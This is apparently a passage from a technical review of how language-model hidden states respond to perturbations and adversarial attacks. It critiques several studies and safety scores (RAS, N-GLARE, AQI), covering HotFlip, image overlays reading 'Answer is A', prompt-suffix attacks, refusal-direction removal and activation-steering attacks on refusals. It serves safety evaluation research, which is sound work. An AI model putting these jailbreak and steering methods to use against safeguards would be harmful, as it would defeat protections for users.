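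The two output measures are divergence, the share of the generated text that someone would have to edit to turn one version into the other, and loss, the average negative log probability the model gives each token. They often give conflicting results. When Chan and colleagues replaced 30% of the tokens or 30% of the words at random, GPT-2's output divergence was nearly the same (0.577 and 0.569), but its loss was 8.57 for tokens and 7.38 for words. At 30%, random characters produced a much higher divergence (0.883) than random tokens but a lower loss (7.21). Raising the share of random characters to 50% increased divergence further but lowered the loss to 6.73.

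Part of the disagreement probably comes from the loss formula, which scores the altered text itself. A random token raises the loss because it is hard to predict, regardless of how it affects the text the model generates afterwards.

The internal measures showed a third pattern, with CKA lowest for random characters and typos and fairly high for shuffling. Random characters and typos reduced intrinsic dimension in the early layers, while random tokens increased it more than any other change did. Random tokens also changed intrinsic dimension more in the GPT-2 models than in the Qwen models, although they raised the GPT-2 models' loss by less. The two families' losses are hard to compare, however, because the models divide text into tokens differently.

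Tokenisation also affects the CKA results. A tokeniser may have a single token for "robust" but split the typo "robudt" into three, which pushes every later token two places along. CKA matches rows by position, so it compares the hidden states of different words. Of the six alterations, only token replacement and shuffling always keep the number of tokens the same. Chan and colleagues warn that the low CKA for characters and typos reflects both this mismatch and real changes in the hidden states. To limit the influence of outlier dimensions, they removed the five with the highest variance before computing CKA. Removing them wouldn't help with outlier tokens, or with important dimensions that vary little.

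Chan and colleagues' comparison of adversarial and random edits avoids the mismatch. Their version of HotFlip, an attack that replaces individual tokens, picks positions at random, uses the model's gradients to shortlist 50 replacements for each, and keeps the one that raises the loss most. As a control, they put random tokens in the same positions that the attack had changed. With up to 30% of tokens replaced, GPT-2's loss was 11.03 under attack and 8.52 under the control, and its output divergence was 0.64 under attack and 0.57 under the control. Both measures were higher under attack in all six models.

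The attack selects tokens to raise the loss, so the higher loss is less informative than the internal results. In GPT-2, the attack also lowered CKA and raised intrinsic dimension more than the random edits did. Both made the same number of edits in the same positions, so the difference must come from the attack's choice of tokens. Chan and colleagues made this internal comparison only for the smallest GPT-2 model at the 30% level. The outputs changed as well, so the experiment shows that hidden states can drift when the outputs get worse, but not that the drift can be detected while the answer is still intact.

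### Images with text written on them

Wani and colleagues come closer to the case where the answer stays the same. They asked vision-language models, which take images as well as text, multiple-choice questions about pictures. They then altered the pictures in ways that don't change the right answer for a human viewer, such as shifting them sideways by up to 16 pixels or writing short text over them. The table shows their results for Qwen3-VL-2B, a small open-weight model. The cosine similarity compares final-layer hidden states just before the model starts an open-ended answer. The flip rate is the share of altered images for which the model's multiple-choice answer changed.

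| Change to the image | Cosine similarity | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|
| Sideways shift | 0.989 | 6.2% |
| Padding or cropping | 0.988 | 6.5% |
| Scaling | 0.984 | 7.9% |
| Scaling and padding | 0.981 | 8.0% |
| Rotation by 30° | 0.963 | 12.2% |
| Text overlay | 0.866 | 19.2% |

The further a type of change moved the hidden states, the more answers it flipped, without exception. The pattern was almost as regular in a second model, Gemma-3-4B, where rotation caused the most drift but text overlays caused the most flips. This is good evidence that drift can help rank types of change by how disruptive they are. It is weaker evidence about any single image, because a stronger change should increase both drift and flips.

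Wani and colleagues judged the size of the drift by comparing it with the drift caused by replacing the image with a random other one. Shifting the image sideways caused 4.1% as much drift, and overlaying text caused 77.7% as much. They conclude that text overlays can move a model's hidden states towards regions that normally belong to different images, even when the answer stays the same.

That conclusion goes further than the evidence. The 77.7% is an average over all altered images, and Wani and colleagues do not say they excluded those whose answers flipped. It also comes from hidden states averaged over a freely worded answer, so a change of wording alone would add to the drift. They acknowledge this problem and prefer other hidden states, but the comparison they stress, with unrelated images, uses the averaged ones. The result was also much weaker in Gemma 3, where overlays caused only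 18% as much drift as an unrelated image in the 4-billion-parameter model and 21% in the 12-billion-parameter one.

The overlays also suggested a different answer. Each read "Answer is A", or B, C or D, and always named an option that the model had not chosen. The hidden states of a model that can read should move in response to such an instruction. Random letters in the same place flipped only 6.4% of answers, and an empty box 4.3%. When Qwen3-VL-2B had originally answered correctly and the overlay named a wrong option, it kept its correct answer 89% of the time. Those cases could as easily be examples of robustness, in which the model read a misleading instruction and did not follow it.

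### Models that reason in hidden states

Many language models write out their reasoning as text before they answer. Latent reasoning models instead carry out the intermediate steps in a few hidden vectors, often around ten, which they never turn into words. *Assessing Adversarial Robustness of Latent Reasoning Models* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests attacks on five text-only models of this kind and three that also take images.

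The attack on the text models put a short string of tokens, found by search, in front of a maths problem. With five tokens, it cut the accuracy of all five models on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, to below 5%. The accuracy of one of them, CODI, fell from 56.0% to 3.9%, while that of Llama-3.2-1B, the ordinary model on which CODI is based, fell only from 40.7% to 25.3%. The attack on the image models changed each pixel by an amount too small to notice. It cut the accuracy of one model, SkiLa, from 68.7% to 1.8% on MMVP, a test of visual details.

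Chen and colleagues then compared the latent vectors with and without the attack. They report that the vectors drifted when the text models failed, but hardly drifted in the image models. One text model, RoT, has latent vectors that are always similar, even for unrelated questions. Its vectors kept a cosine similarity of 0.94 under attack while its accuracy collapsed, but this is weak evidence that RoT is an exception to the pattern. The last column of the table therefore gives the cosine distance under attack divided by the average cosine distance between different GSM8K questions.

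| Text model | Similarity under attack | Similarity between questions | Relative drift |
|---|---|---|---|
| CODI | 0.76 | 0.28 | 33% |
| SIM-CoT | 0.77 | 0.46 | 43% |
| PCCoT | 0.78 | 0.56 | 49% |
| CoLaR | 0.89 | 0.64 | 30% |
| RoT | 0.94 | 0.84 | 40% |

By this measure, RoT drifted about as much as the others. SkiLa's latent vectors also drifted more than their high similarity under attack suggests. On MMVP, that similarity was 0.978, but the baseline similarity between different questions was 0.980, so the attack moved the vectors as far as a completely different question would have.

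A baseline cannot show whether the movement affected the answer, so Chen and colleagues gave each model an original question together with the latent vectors from the attacked version. CoLaR's accuracy fell from 27.3% to 1.0%, so its latent vectors clearly affect the answer. RoT's accuracy fell only from 24.3% to 23.7%. SkiLa's stayed at 68.7%, and was still 68.0% when the researchers replaced the latent vectors with zeros. The drift in RoT's latent vectors therefore explains little of its failure under attack.

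Since the attack changed SkiLa's answers, the hidden states responsible must lie outside the latent vectors that Chen and colleagues compared. They suspect that the attack shifts the model's preferred answer before the latent reasoning begins. Low drift in one part of a model is therefore not evidence that an attack left the rest unchanged.

### Does more drift mean more failures?

Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Many Perturbations, Shared Failure Dynamics*, took 399 multiple-choice exam questions that Qwen3-32B had answered correctly and tested the model on six rewrites of each, for example with added irrelevant information. Of the 2,394 rewrites, 193 led to a wrong answer. For 92 questions, the model got some rewrites wrong and others right, so Hu and colleagues could pair a wrong answer with a right answer to the same question. In 68% of these pairs, the hidden state had moved further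 for the rewrite that the model got wrong, compared with 50% expected by chance. Because each pair comes from a single question, this result can't be explained by some questions being harder than others.

Drift thus contains some information about failure. This is expected, because if hidden states moved in random directions, a longer move would on average go further in whichever direction changes the answer. But the relationship is loose, and in almost a third of the pairs the rewrite that failed had moved the hidden states less. Hu and colleagues prove that two changes of equal length can have different effects on an output, for the same reason as in the toy case. They also found that direction mattered when they deliberately changed hidden states by equal amounts.

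This suggests measuring only the part of the drift that affects the answer. Hu and colleagues tried to do so at the model's middle layer with a linear approximation like the formula $m + g \cdot (h' - h)$. They evaluated it by the chance that a randomly chosen failing rewrite gets a higher risk score than a randomly chosen successful one, where guessing gives 0.5. The approximation reached 0.683, while the margin on the original question reached 0.869 without any information about the rewrite. The margin is the gap between the model's scores for the right answer and for its closest rival. The layers between the middle layer and the output can distort, amplify or cancel a change, so it is hard to calculate which direction at the middle layer affects the answer.

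Hu and colleagues did better with a different combination. When they added the size of the drift at layer 52 of 64, and its growth over the next two layers, to the original margin, the score rose from 0.869 to 0.953. They chose those layers using results on the same questions, so 0.953 may be too high. On rewrites of questions from a different reasoning test, the combination scored 0.926 and the margin alone scored 0.956, but only 15 of those rewrites failed, too few to show which is better. The margin is easier to obtain because it requires only the model's next-token scores.

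## Can safety be scored from hidden states without generating answers?

Drift compares two inputs within one model, but developers often need to compare whole models, for example to check that a chat model still refuses harmful requests after further training. They usually measure the ASR again for every new version. Some researchers have instead built static diagnostics that turn a model's hidden states into a single safety score without generating or judging text. These diagnostics are also useful where the law restricts generation, as with child sexual abuse material, the case that motivates *Evaluation without Generation*.

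The Refusal Alignment Score (RAS) measures how closely a model's hidden states still match the refusal direction of a trusted related model. N-GLARE tracks hidden states through a conversation. The Alignment Quality Index measures how far apart harmful and harmless text are in a model's hidden states.

### From a refusal direction to a score out of 100

*RAS* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents a score designed for open-weight models, which other people often retrain and republish. It uses three model families, Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-3-4B and Qwen2.5-7B, with the developer's official chat model as the reference in each. The procedure, called SafeVec, has five stages.

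The first stage finds the reference model's refusal direction at every layer from the last-token hidden states of 11 harmful and 11 harmless prompts. The direction at layer $\ell$, scaled to length 1, is $\hat r_\ell$.

In the second stage, they choose a run of neighbouring layers, $W$, where the direction separates harmful from harmless prompts clearly and steadily. They choose it by eye and by how well the layers separate models whose safety they already know. $W$ is layers 22–30 for Llama, 27–29 for Gemma and 22–26 for Qwen.

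The third stage measures how well other models match the direction. It uses the 11 harmful prompts, $U$, and 11 jailbreak prompts, $J$, which wrap the same requests in role play, an academic pretext or threats. For a model $M$, the raw score is

$$s(M) = \tfrac12 \operatorname*{mean}_{\ell \in W,\; x \in U} \cos\big(h^M_\ell(x), \hat r_\ell\big) + \tfrac12 \operatorname*{mean}_{\ell \in W,\; x \in J} \cos\big(h^M_\ell(x), \hat r_\ell\big).$$

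The researchers calculate it for the reference and for five to seven calibration models from the same family. Some of these are ordinary variants, and others are "uncensored" or "abliterated" versions, whose makers have weakened or removed the refusals.

The fourth stage converts raw scores to a scale from 0 to 100, using the ASRs of the reference and the calibration models. Let $d(M) = s(M_{\text{ref}}) - s(M)$ be a model's drop below the reference. Let $b$ be the median drop among calibration models with an ASR of at least 80%, so that $d/b = 1$ means a drop typical of a very unsafe model. A further factor, $\gamma$, is larger for families in which a given drop goes with a bigger rise in ASR. The final score is

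$$\mathrm{RAS}(M) = \frac{100}{1 + \exp\!\big[5\,\big(\gamma\, d(M)/b - 0.75\big)\big]}.$$

In the fifth stage, the researchers keep all these settings fixed and score new models. Each new model only has to process the 22 harmful and jailbreak prompts, without writing any replies.

Huang and colleagues work through an example with a Llama model whose refusal direction they had weakened in eight rounds. Its raw score is −0.116 and the reference's is 0.238, so the drop is 0.354. With $b = 0.378$ and $\gamma = 0.971$, the adjusted drop is 0.910 and the RAS is 31.0. The model complied with 81.5% of harmful requests and resisted the other 18.5%, so the RAS does not estimate the share of requests a model refuses.

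The formula also gives every reference model the same score. A reference has no drop below itself, so its RAS is always

$$\frac{100}{1 + e^{-3.75}} \approx 97.70.$$

The three references complied with 10.6% (Llama), 23.0% (Gemma) and 23.6% (Qwen) of harmful requests, but all three score 97.70. RAS can show that a variant has moved away from its reference, but not whether the reference itself was safe.

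### How well does RAS match behaviour?

Huang and colleagues tested RAS on 18 variants not used for calibration, six per family. Each variant also responded to harmful requests from HEx-PHI, a test set covering 11 categories of prohibited use, and a language-model judge decided whether it had complied. The table compares RAS with 100 × (1 − ASR). Pearson correlation measures how closely the points fit a straight line, and Spearman correlation measures how well the two rankings match.

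| Family | Pearson | Spearman | Pairs in the same order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 0.926 | 0.943 | 14 of 15 |
| Gemma | 0.994 | 0.771 | 12 of 15 |
| Qwen | 0.952 | 0.943 | 14 of 15 |
| All 18 models | 0.934 | 0.851 | 127 of 153 (83%) |

These correlations are high for a score that uses so few prompts, but the rankings are uncertain because each family has six models. The 95% confidence interval for Gemma's Spearman correlation runs from 0.00 to 1.00, so the data are compatible with no relationship between the rankings.

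Gemma's Pearson correlation is still nearly perfect, probably because the variants fall into two groups. Judging by their names, three of the six had their refusals deliberately removed. A score that only separated these three from the others would get all nine pairs that mix the two groups right. Guessing would get half of the remaining six right, for a total of 12 out of 15, the same as Gemma's result. The Llama and Qwen results are better, although those families also include variants with obviously weakened refusals.

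The ASR in this comparison comes from harmful requests without jailbreaks, so the study shows that RAS tracks how often models refuse direct requests. It doesn't test whether RAS predicts resistance to jailbreaks, even though half of the raw score comes from jailbreak prompts.

The calibration models show how RAS can go wrong. They helped set the scale, so they are not among the 18 test models and don't lower the reported correlations. Lexi-Uncensored-V2, a Llama variant, complied with 93.9% of harmful requests, while Nemotron-Nano, another Llama variant, complied with only 28.1%. Yet Lexi's alignment on the harmful prompts was still positive, at 0.064, close to Nemotron-Nano's 0.074. The formula would give Lexi a RAS of about 68, but only about 35 to a different uncensored variant that complied with fewer requests (63.3%).

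The miss may come from how SafeVec finds its direction, which is by subtracting the hidden states of harmless prompts from those of harmful ones. The result captures anything that differs between the two sets, including the model's recognition that a request is harmful. Training can teach a model to comply without removing that recognition, just as a jailbreak can suppress a refusal while the hidden states still represent the request as harmful. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that their direction may mix recognition of harm with refusal, but their measurements do not identify the cause of the miss.

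The other example is a Gemma variant that, judging by its name, was trained on another model's reasoning. Its alignment on harmful prompts was −0.026, compared with 0.037 for the Gemma reference, so RAS ranks it as less safe. But it complied with only 7.6% of harmful requests, compared with 23.0% for the reference. The extra training may have changed the hidden states so much that the reference's direction no longer marks refusal in this model. Its ASR could also be too low, because the test cut off replies after 512 tokens, and a model that reasons at length might not have reached its answer by then.

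RAS did best in a more controlled test. Huang and colleagues took the Llama reference and weakened its refusal directions in 12 rounds. In every round, the raw score fell and the ASR rose, with the ASR going from 10.6% to 90.3% overall. After two rounds, the raw score had gone through 28% of its total fall, but the ASR only 11% of its total rise. A score based on hidden states can therefore reflect damage that has so far had little effect on the replies. But this was an easy case, because each round removed nearly the same feature that RAS measures. Ordinary training could weaken refusals in other ways.

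The choice of prompts seems to matter less. For the Llama reference, four alternative sets of 33 prompts gave refusal directions close to the original, with an average cosine similarity of 0.94 between sets. Huang and colleagues did not test whether using different prompts would change the ranking of the variants.

### Following hidden states through a conversation

RAS needs a reference model with compatible hidden states, so it cannot score an unrelated model. In *N-GLARE*, Lin, Yang and colleagues (2025) sought a score that works across model families. They look at how hidden states change during a conversation, since many jailbreaks start with harmless messages and approach the harmful request over several turns.

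N-GLARE uses four kinds of conversation:

- **Benign (B):** ordinary conversations.
- **Jailbreak (J):** stored conversations from datasets of multi-turn attacks.
- **Plain query (P):** the harmful request behind the attack, put to the model directly and repeatedly.
- **Ideal refusal (R):** the same user messages as in J, but with a fixed refusal in place of each reply.

The model under test processes the stored text without writing any replies, and the researchers record the last token's hidden state at each point where the model would start a reply. They average these states within the lower, middle and upper layers. Each conversation becomes a series of points, $h_1, h_2, \ldots$, called a trajectory. Trajectories have different lengths, so the researchers also give each point a progress value between 0 and 1, the share of the total distance travelled so far.

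The next step describes what is normal for the model. Principal component analysis finds the few directions in which the benign hidden states vary most. Together with the benign average $\mu$, these directions, written as the columns of a matrix $V$, define the benign subspace. The part of a hidden state that lies outside it is

$$r(h) = (h - \mu) - V V^\top (h - \mu).$$

The turning angle $\theta_t$ compares the trajectory's next step with this outside part:

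$$\cos\theta_t = \frac{(h_{t+1} - h_t) \cdot r(h_t)}{\|h_{t+1} - h_t\|\,\|r(h_t)\|}.$$

A turning angle below 90° means the conversation is moving the model further from its benign states, and one above 90° means it is moving the model back toward them. Suppose each hidden state has two numbers and the benign subspace is the horizontal axis. At (3, 1), the part outside the subspace is (0, 1). A step to (4, 2) has a turning angle of 45°, a step sideways to (4, 1) has an angle of 90°, and a step down to (3, 0) has an angle of 180°.

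Lin and colleagues then compare the angles in two kinds of conversation. They divide progress into slices and, within each slice, calculate the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two distributions of angles, $P$ and $Q$:

$$\mathrm{JS}(P, Q) = \tfrac12 \mathrm{KL}(P \,\|\, M) + \tfrac12 \mathrm{KL}(Q \,\|\, M), \qquad M = \tfrac12 (P + Q).$$

Here KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one distribution differs from another. With logarithms to base 2, JS is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they do not overlap. For example, if we divide the angles into two groups, those below 90° and the rest, and 80% of jailbreak angles but 20% of benign angles are below 90°, the divergence is 0.28. Adding up the slices and averaging over the three layer groups gives the Jensen–Shannon separability, or JSS.

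The final safety score is the average of two ratios:

$$\tfrac12 \cdot \frac{\mathrm{JSS}(J, B)}{\mathrm{JSS}(P, B)} + \tfrac12 \cdot \frac{\min_i \mathrm{JSS}_i(J, R)}{\max_i \mathrm{JSS}_i(J, R)},$$

where $i$ runs over the slices. The first ratio is high if the model separates jailbreaks from benign conversations almost as clearly as it separates plain harmful requests from them. The second is high if jailbreak and refusal conversations stay equally distinct throughout. Lin and colleagues expect this separation to collapse near the end of a successful jailbreak.

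Both ratios can be high even when a model barely separates harmful requests from benign conversations. Weak separation for plain harmful requests makes the first ratio's denominator small, which raises the score. In the second ratio, a constant separation of 0.02 gives a perfect 1, while a separation that varies between 0.3 and 0.6 gives 0.5.

### Does N-GLARE reproduce red-teaming rankings?

In experiments on more than 40 models, Lin and colleagues compared the N-GLARE ranking with one from red-teaming, or attacking the models and judging their replies. The red-teaming ranking averages the results of 21 tests with over 7,000 cases. They measured agreement with Kendall's tau, the share of model pairs that both rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. RAS's 83% agreement would be a tau of 0.66. Lin and colleagues describe their own tau values as consistently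 high and statistically significant, with near-perfect agreement in some subsets of models and a mild decrease as they add more.

Agreement appears much weaker in the individual scores in the paper's appendix. Applying the published formula to 35 of the listed models gives a tau of only about 0.1, so the two rankings agree on roughly 55% of pairs, compared with 50% by chance. Lin and colleagues may have made an adjustment that isn't in the formula. Examples from the appendix show that the same score can work in one model family and fail in another.

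| Model | N-GLARE score | Red-teaming score (higher is safer) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.37 | 51.2 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.50 | 68.8 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.59 | 79.4 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.16 | 80.0 |
| Llama-3-70B | 0.62 | 59.4 |

N-GLARE ranks these three Qwen models correctly but reverses the two Llama models. It gives the smaller Llama the lowest score of all 35 models, even though that model did better under attack than almost any other. The paper therefore needs stronger evidence for its claim that N-GLARE can rank models from different families.

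The ranking also depends on the stored conversations. Lin and colleagues repeated the measurement on ten models with four attack datasets. Rankings from two datasets had an average Kendall's tau of 0.54, which means that almost a quarter of model pairs were ordered differently. Changing the benign dataset had a similar effect. The score therefore cannot reliably order models of similar safety, although Lin and colleagues consider the rankings stable.

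### Does separability give early warning?

A score that doesn't work for comparing different models could still be useful for following one model through training. Lin and colleagues tested this with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of replies to make one reply more likely and the other less likely. The forward version trained the model to prefer safe replies, and the inverse version trained it to prefer harmful ones. They repeated the training with various settings and tracked separability, the refusal rate (the share of replies that contain phrases such as "I'm sorry") and the unsafe rate (the share that Qwen3Guard, a safety classifier, labels as unsafe).

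Separability tended to change before the refusal rate. Under inverse DPO, it changed first in about 76% of runs. Under forward DPO, the separability of jailbreak and refusal conversations changed first in 74% of runs, by a median of 4.4 steps, and the separability of jailbreak and benign conversations changed first in 64%, by a median of 1.4 steps. Lin and colleagues conclude that separability is a "robust early-warning signal" of declining safety.

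The results for the unsafe rate do not support that conclusion. The separability of jailbreak and refusal conversations changed before the unsafe rate in 45% of runs and after it in 48%. The separability of jailbreak and benign conversations led the unsafe rate by a median of only 0.6 steps. A change in separability was an early sign that the model would use fewer refusal phrases, but it gave almost no advance warning of more harmful replies, which developers would most want to know about.

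If separability changes at the same time as the unsafe rate but before the refusal rate, then the unsafe rate probably also changes before the refusal rate. A developer who already measures the unsafe rate would then get little extra warning from N-GLARE, although N-GLARE takes less compute. A usable alarm would also need a threshold and a known false-alarm rate, and the share of runs in which one curve changes before another provides neither.

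The link with refusal phrases fits a separate analysis in which Lin and colleagues measured how much probability a model assigns to refusal-like tokens at each stage of a jailbreak. This probability correlated with the separability of jailbreak and refusal conversations, with coefficients of 0.54 to 0.70 depending on the layer group.

### Clusters of harmful and harmless text

*Beyond Refusals* (Borah, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) proposes a simpler measure, the Alignment Quality Index (AQI). It treats hidden states for safe and unsafe text as two clusters of points and measures how well separated they are. Each point is a weighted average of one example's hidden states across layers. The weights are trained to push the two clusters apart, which in itself favours a high score.

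The AQI is the average of two standard measures of cluster quality: the inverse of the Xie–Beni index (XBI) and the Calinski–Harabasz index (CHI). Borah and colleagues describe them as capturing local compactness and global separation. For two clusters of equal size, however, they measure the same thing. Let $D$ be the distance between the cluster centres, $v$ the average squared distance of a point from its own centre, and $n$ the total number of points. Then

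$$\frac{1}{\mathrm{XBI}} = \frac{D^2}{v}, \qquad \mathrm{CHI} = \frac{n-2}{4} \cdot \frac{D^2}{v}.$$

With 1,000 points, the CHI is always about 250 times the other term, so combining them adds no information. In effect, the AQI is the squared distance between the clusters relative to their spread.

The choice of text is a bigger problem. The safe prompts come from MMLU, a set of exam questions, and include "Who discovered penicillin?" The unsafe ones come from other datasets and include questions about laundering money. The two sets differ in topic and style as well as harmfulness, so even a model that never refuses could separate them. Borah and colleagues acknowledge that topic could produce misleading clusters.

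The main test by Borah and colleagues covers four conditions based on Llama-2-Chat 7B. The AQI was 0.85, 0.78, 0.65 and 0.40, and the scores from G-Eval, which uses GPT-4 to rate the replies, were 0.82, 0.75, 0.60 and 0.42. Both measures rank the conditions in the same order, but the test includes only three different models, because the fourth condition is the first model facing hostile prompts. They did not compare the AQI with the attack success rate (ASR).

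They also argue that the AQI detects hidden damage. When they trained a model further on ordinary chat data, its AQI fell from 0.85 to 0.68, while its G-Eval score barely changed, from 0.83 to 0.82. The drop in AQI could be an early sign of weaker safety or a harmless change in how the model represents text. Later failures by the same model would help show which, but the study reports none.

In another test, raising the temperature from 0.2 to 1.0 lowered the G-Eval score from 0.82 to 0.42, while the AQI stayed between 0.81 and 0.84. Borah and colleagues count this stability as an advantage, but the higher temperature did make the replies worse, and the AQI barely reflected that.

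### What each score needs and what it can rank

| | RAS | N-GLARE | AQI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text to run through the model | 22 short prompts per new model | Stored attack, benign and refusal conversations | Labelled safe and unsafe prompts with replies |
| Reference model | Yes, from the same family | No | No |
| ASRs needed to set the scale | Yes, for the reference and calibration models | No | No |
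| Best-supported use | Finding variants of one model with weakened refusals | Following refusal during training | Comparing versions of one model, on limited evidence |
| Ranking across families | 81% of pairs correct after calibration | Claimed, but the published scores disagree | Not without further calibration |

RAS needs the most preparation but has the strongest evidence behind it. Its calibration matters only for comparing families and for giving the numbers a common scale. It does not change the ranking within a family, because the formula always gives a higher RAS to the model with the higher raw score. When Huang and colleagues varied the constant 0.75 in the formula, scores changed by up to 20 points on average, but the ranking stayed the same. The scale is therefore partly arbitrary, and a fixed pass mark, such as a RAS of 80, would mean little.

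An evaluator without suitable calibration models can create some by weakening the reference in steps, as Huang and colleagues did for Llama. This changed the scores of the weakened models by only 3.2 points on average. Each weakened version still needs an ASR, so RAS requires generating and judging replies, but only during set-up.

Averaging the probability of a refusal token over the same harmful prompts might work as well, and would not require generating replies, choosing layers or finding a reference model. Output scores predicted failures fairly well in Hu and colleagues' study of reworded exam questions. Huang and colleagues did not compare RAS with a score of this kind, and Lin and colleagues used refusal-token probabilities only to interpret separability. It is therefore unclear how much information these hidden-state scores add to next-token probabilities.

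## How large a push on the hidden states makes a model comply?

RAS and the other static scores are computed without changing the hidden states, so they give only indirect evidence of how close a refusing model is to complying. A more direct test is to add a latent perturbation to the hidden states and measure how large it must be before the model stops refusing.

As with drift, the direction of the push matters as well as its length. Each hidden state in Llama-3.1-8B has 4,096 numbers, so a random push typically has only about $1/\sqrt{4096}$, or 1/64, of its length along any one direction. If a single direction controlled the reply, a random push would have to be about 64 times as long as the best push to have the same effect.

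Researchers first used such pushes as attacks. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Large Language Models* (Schwinn, Dobre and colleagues, 2023) altered the vectors that enter the first layer of open-weight models, with no limit on the size of the change. *Soft Prompt Threats* (Schwinn, Dobre and colleagues, 2024) proposed the same kind of attack for investigating what a model knows, again without a limit, to find the worst case. *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs* (Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues, 2024) pushed on deeper layers during training to teach models to refuse despite the disturbance. It limited the length of the push at each layer but still tested the trained models with prompts. *Probing the Robustness of Large Language Models Safety to Latent Perturbations* (Gu, Huang and colleagues, 2025; revised July 2026) then used pushes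 to evaluate models.

### A random push at each layer in turn

In the revised study, Gu and colleagues ran 100 harmful requests through 12 open-weight models. Their Activation Steering Attack adds a random vector to the hidden state at one layer before the model generates each token of its reply. They repeated the attack at every layer, so a model with 32 layers produced 32 perturbed replies to each request. They used another language model, QwQ-32B, to judge whether each reply was harmful.

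The push starts as a list of random numbers, $\delta$. Gu and colleagues rescale it to have the same mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ as the numbers in the hidden state $h$:

$$\delta' = \mu(h) + \frac{\delta - \mu(\delta)}{\sigma(\delta)}\,\sigma(h), \qquad h' = h + \delta'.$$

The rescaling is meant to keep the replies readable. Without it, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct wrote strings of repeated words, and the average perplexity of its replies, a measure of how improbable the text is, rose from 886 to 623,489. With rescaling, it was 702. The Qwen models' perplexity stayed low with or without rescaling. One possible reason is that an unscaled push has a length of about 64 in Llama-3.1-8B, however long the hidden state is, and a push of the same length can disturb one model far more than another.

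Gu and colleagues also track how likely the model is to give its original reply $y$ to the request $x$. They use the negative log-likelihood (NLL):

$$\mathrm{NLL}(x, y) = -\sum_{t=1}^{|y|} \log p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}).$$

If a refusal has ten tokens and the model gives each a probability of 0.9, the refusal's negative log-likelihood (NLL) is about 1.1. If a push lowers each probability to 0.5, the NLL rises to 6.9. Measuring the NLL requires no judge and no list of harmful replies to aim for. Random pushes raised it in all four models for which Gu and colleagues plot it. But the NLL rises whenever the original refusal becomes less likely, even if the model refuses in different words or writes nonsense instead, so a rise doesn't show that the model will comply.

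The main results therefore come from judged replies. Let $A_i^{(\ell)}$ be 1 if the model gives a harmful reply to request $i$ when the push is at layer $\ell$, and 0 otherwise. For $N$ requests, Gu and colleagues define three rates:

$$\text{each layer: } R_\ell = \frac1N \sum_{i=1}^N A_i^{(\ell)}, \qquad \text{worst layer: } \max_\ell R_\ell, \qquad \text{any layer: } \frac1N \sum_{i=1}^N \max_\ell A_i^{(\ell)}.$$

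Suppose a model has two layers and is given two requests. If it complies with the first only when pushed at layer 1 and with the second only when pushed at layer 2, the compliance rate at each layer is 50%. The worst-layer rate is therefore 50%, but the any-layer rate is 100%.

The table gives the results for six of the models. The last column is a calculation from the published rates, explained below.

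| Model | Layers | No push | Worst layer | Any layer | Chance per layer that would give the any-layer rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 28 | 12% | 47% | 94% | 9.6% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct | 28 | 11% | 43% | 80% | 5.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Base | 32 | 49% | 66% | 98% | 11.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 32 | 18% | 42% | 92% | 7.6% |
| Llama-2-13B-Chat | 40 | 6% | 23% | 52% | 1.8% |
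| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | 80 | 11% | 33% | 77% | 1.8% |

### Dozens of tries per request

The any-layer rates are the most striking, but they count many tries. If a request had an 8% chance of success at each of 32 layers, and the layers were independent, its chance of succeeding at least once would be

$$1 - (1 - 0.08)^{32} \approx 93\%.$$

The last column of the table uses this formula to calculate the chance per layer from the any-layer rate. For Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, an independent chance of under 2% at each of 80 layers would be enough to produce the any-layer rate of 77%.

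The rates without a push come from one try per request, so comparing 18% with 92% mixes the effect of the push with the effect of 31 extra tries. Extra tries can have a large effect on their own, as Chouldechova and colleagues found with plain requests. Schwinn and colleagues (2024) saw one attack's success rate rise from 68.5% to 100% when they checked the model's replies throughout the search and counted any success.

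Judge errors accumulate in the same way. Gu and colleagues found that the judge, QwQ-32B, agreed with human labels on 79% of the replies they checked, but they do not say how many of its errors were false alarms. If it wrongly flagged 5% of harmless replies, independently of one another, a request with 32 harmless replies would have about an 81% chance of at least one false alarm.

However, many small independent chances cannot explain all the results. A push at the worst layer alone produced harmful replies to 42% of requests in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, far more than 8%. Gu and colleagues also found that a request that succeeded at one layer usually succeeded at many others.

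This overlap is only partial. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the any-layer rate is 50 percentage points higher than the worst-layer rate, so half of the requests succeeded at some layer but failed at the worst one. Some of the stripes may also come from the 18% of requests that received a harmful reply without any push. The data suggest that some requests are vulnerable at almost every layer, while others succeed at only a few and raise the any-layer rate mainly because there are so many tries.

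The worst-layer rate is a better summary, but it has a milder form of the same problem. Suppose the true rate were 35% at every layer. With 100 requests, each measured rate would typically be off by about 5 points, and the highest of 32 independent measurements would average about 45%. The real bias is probably smaller because the same requests tend to succeed at several layers. An evaluator can avoid this bias by using half of the requests to choose the worst layer and the other half to measure its rate.

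The effect of safety training looks different depending on which rate is used. Gu and colleagues conclude that ordinary tests may overestimate the safety of Instruct models, because their any-layer rates are similar to those of the base models, which have not had safety training. But both rates are near 100%, which leaves little room for a difference. At the worst layer, the gap between the base and Instruct versions of Llama-3.1-8B is 24 points, compared with 31 points without a push. For Qwen-2.5-7B, the gap grows from 15 points to 20. It shrinks a lot only for Llama-3.2-3B, from 34 points to 12.

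Gu and colleagues also report that their push greatly strengthens GCG, the search for a prompt suffix, but their results give little evidence that the two attacks reinforce each other. On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, GCG alone succeeded for 14% of requests and the combination for 93%. The combined figure is an any-layer rate, though, and the push alone reached 92%. In four of the six models tested, the combination did worse than the push alone had done in the main experiment, although the settings may have differed.

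### Different directions, different results

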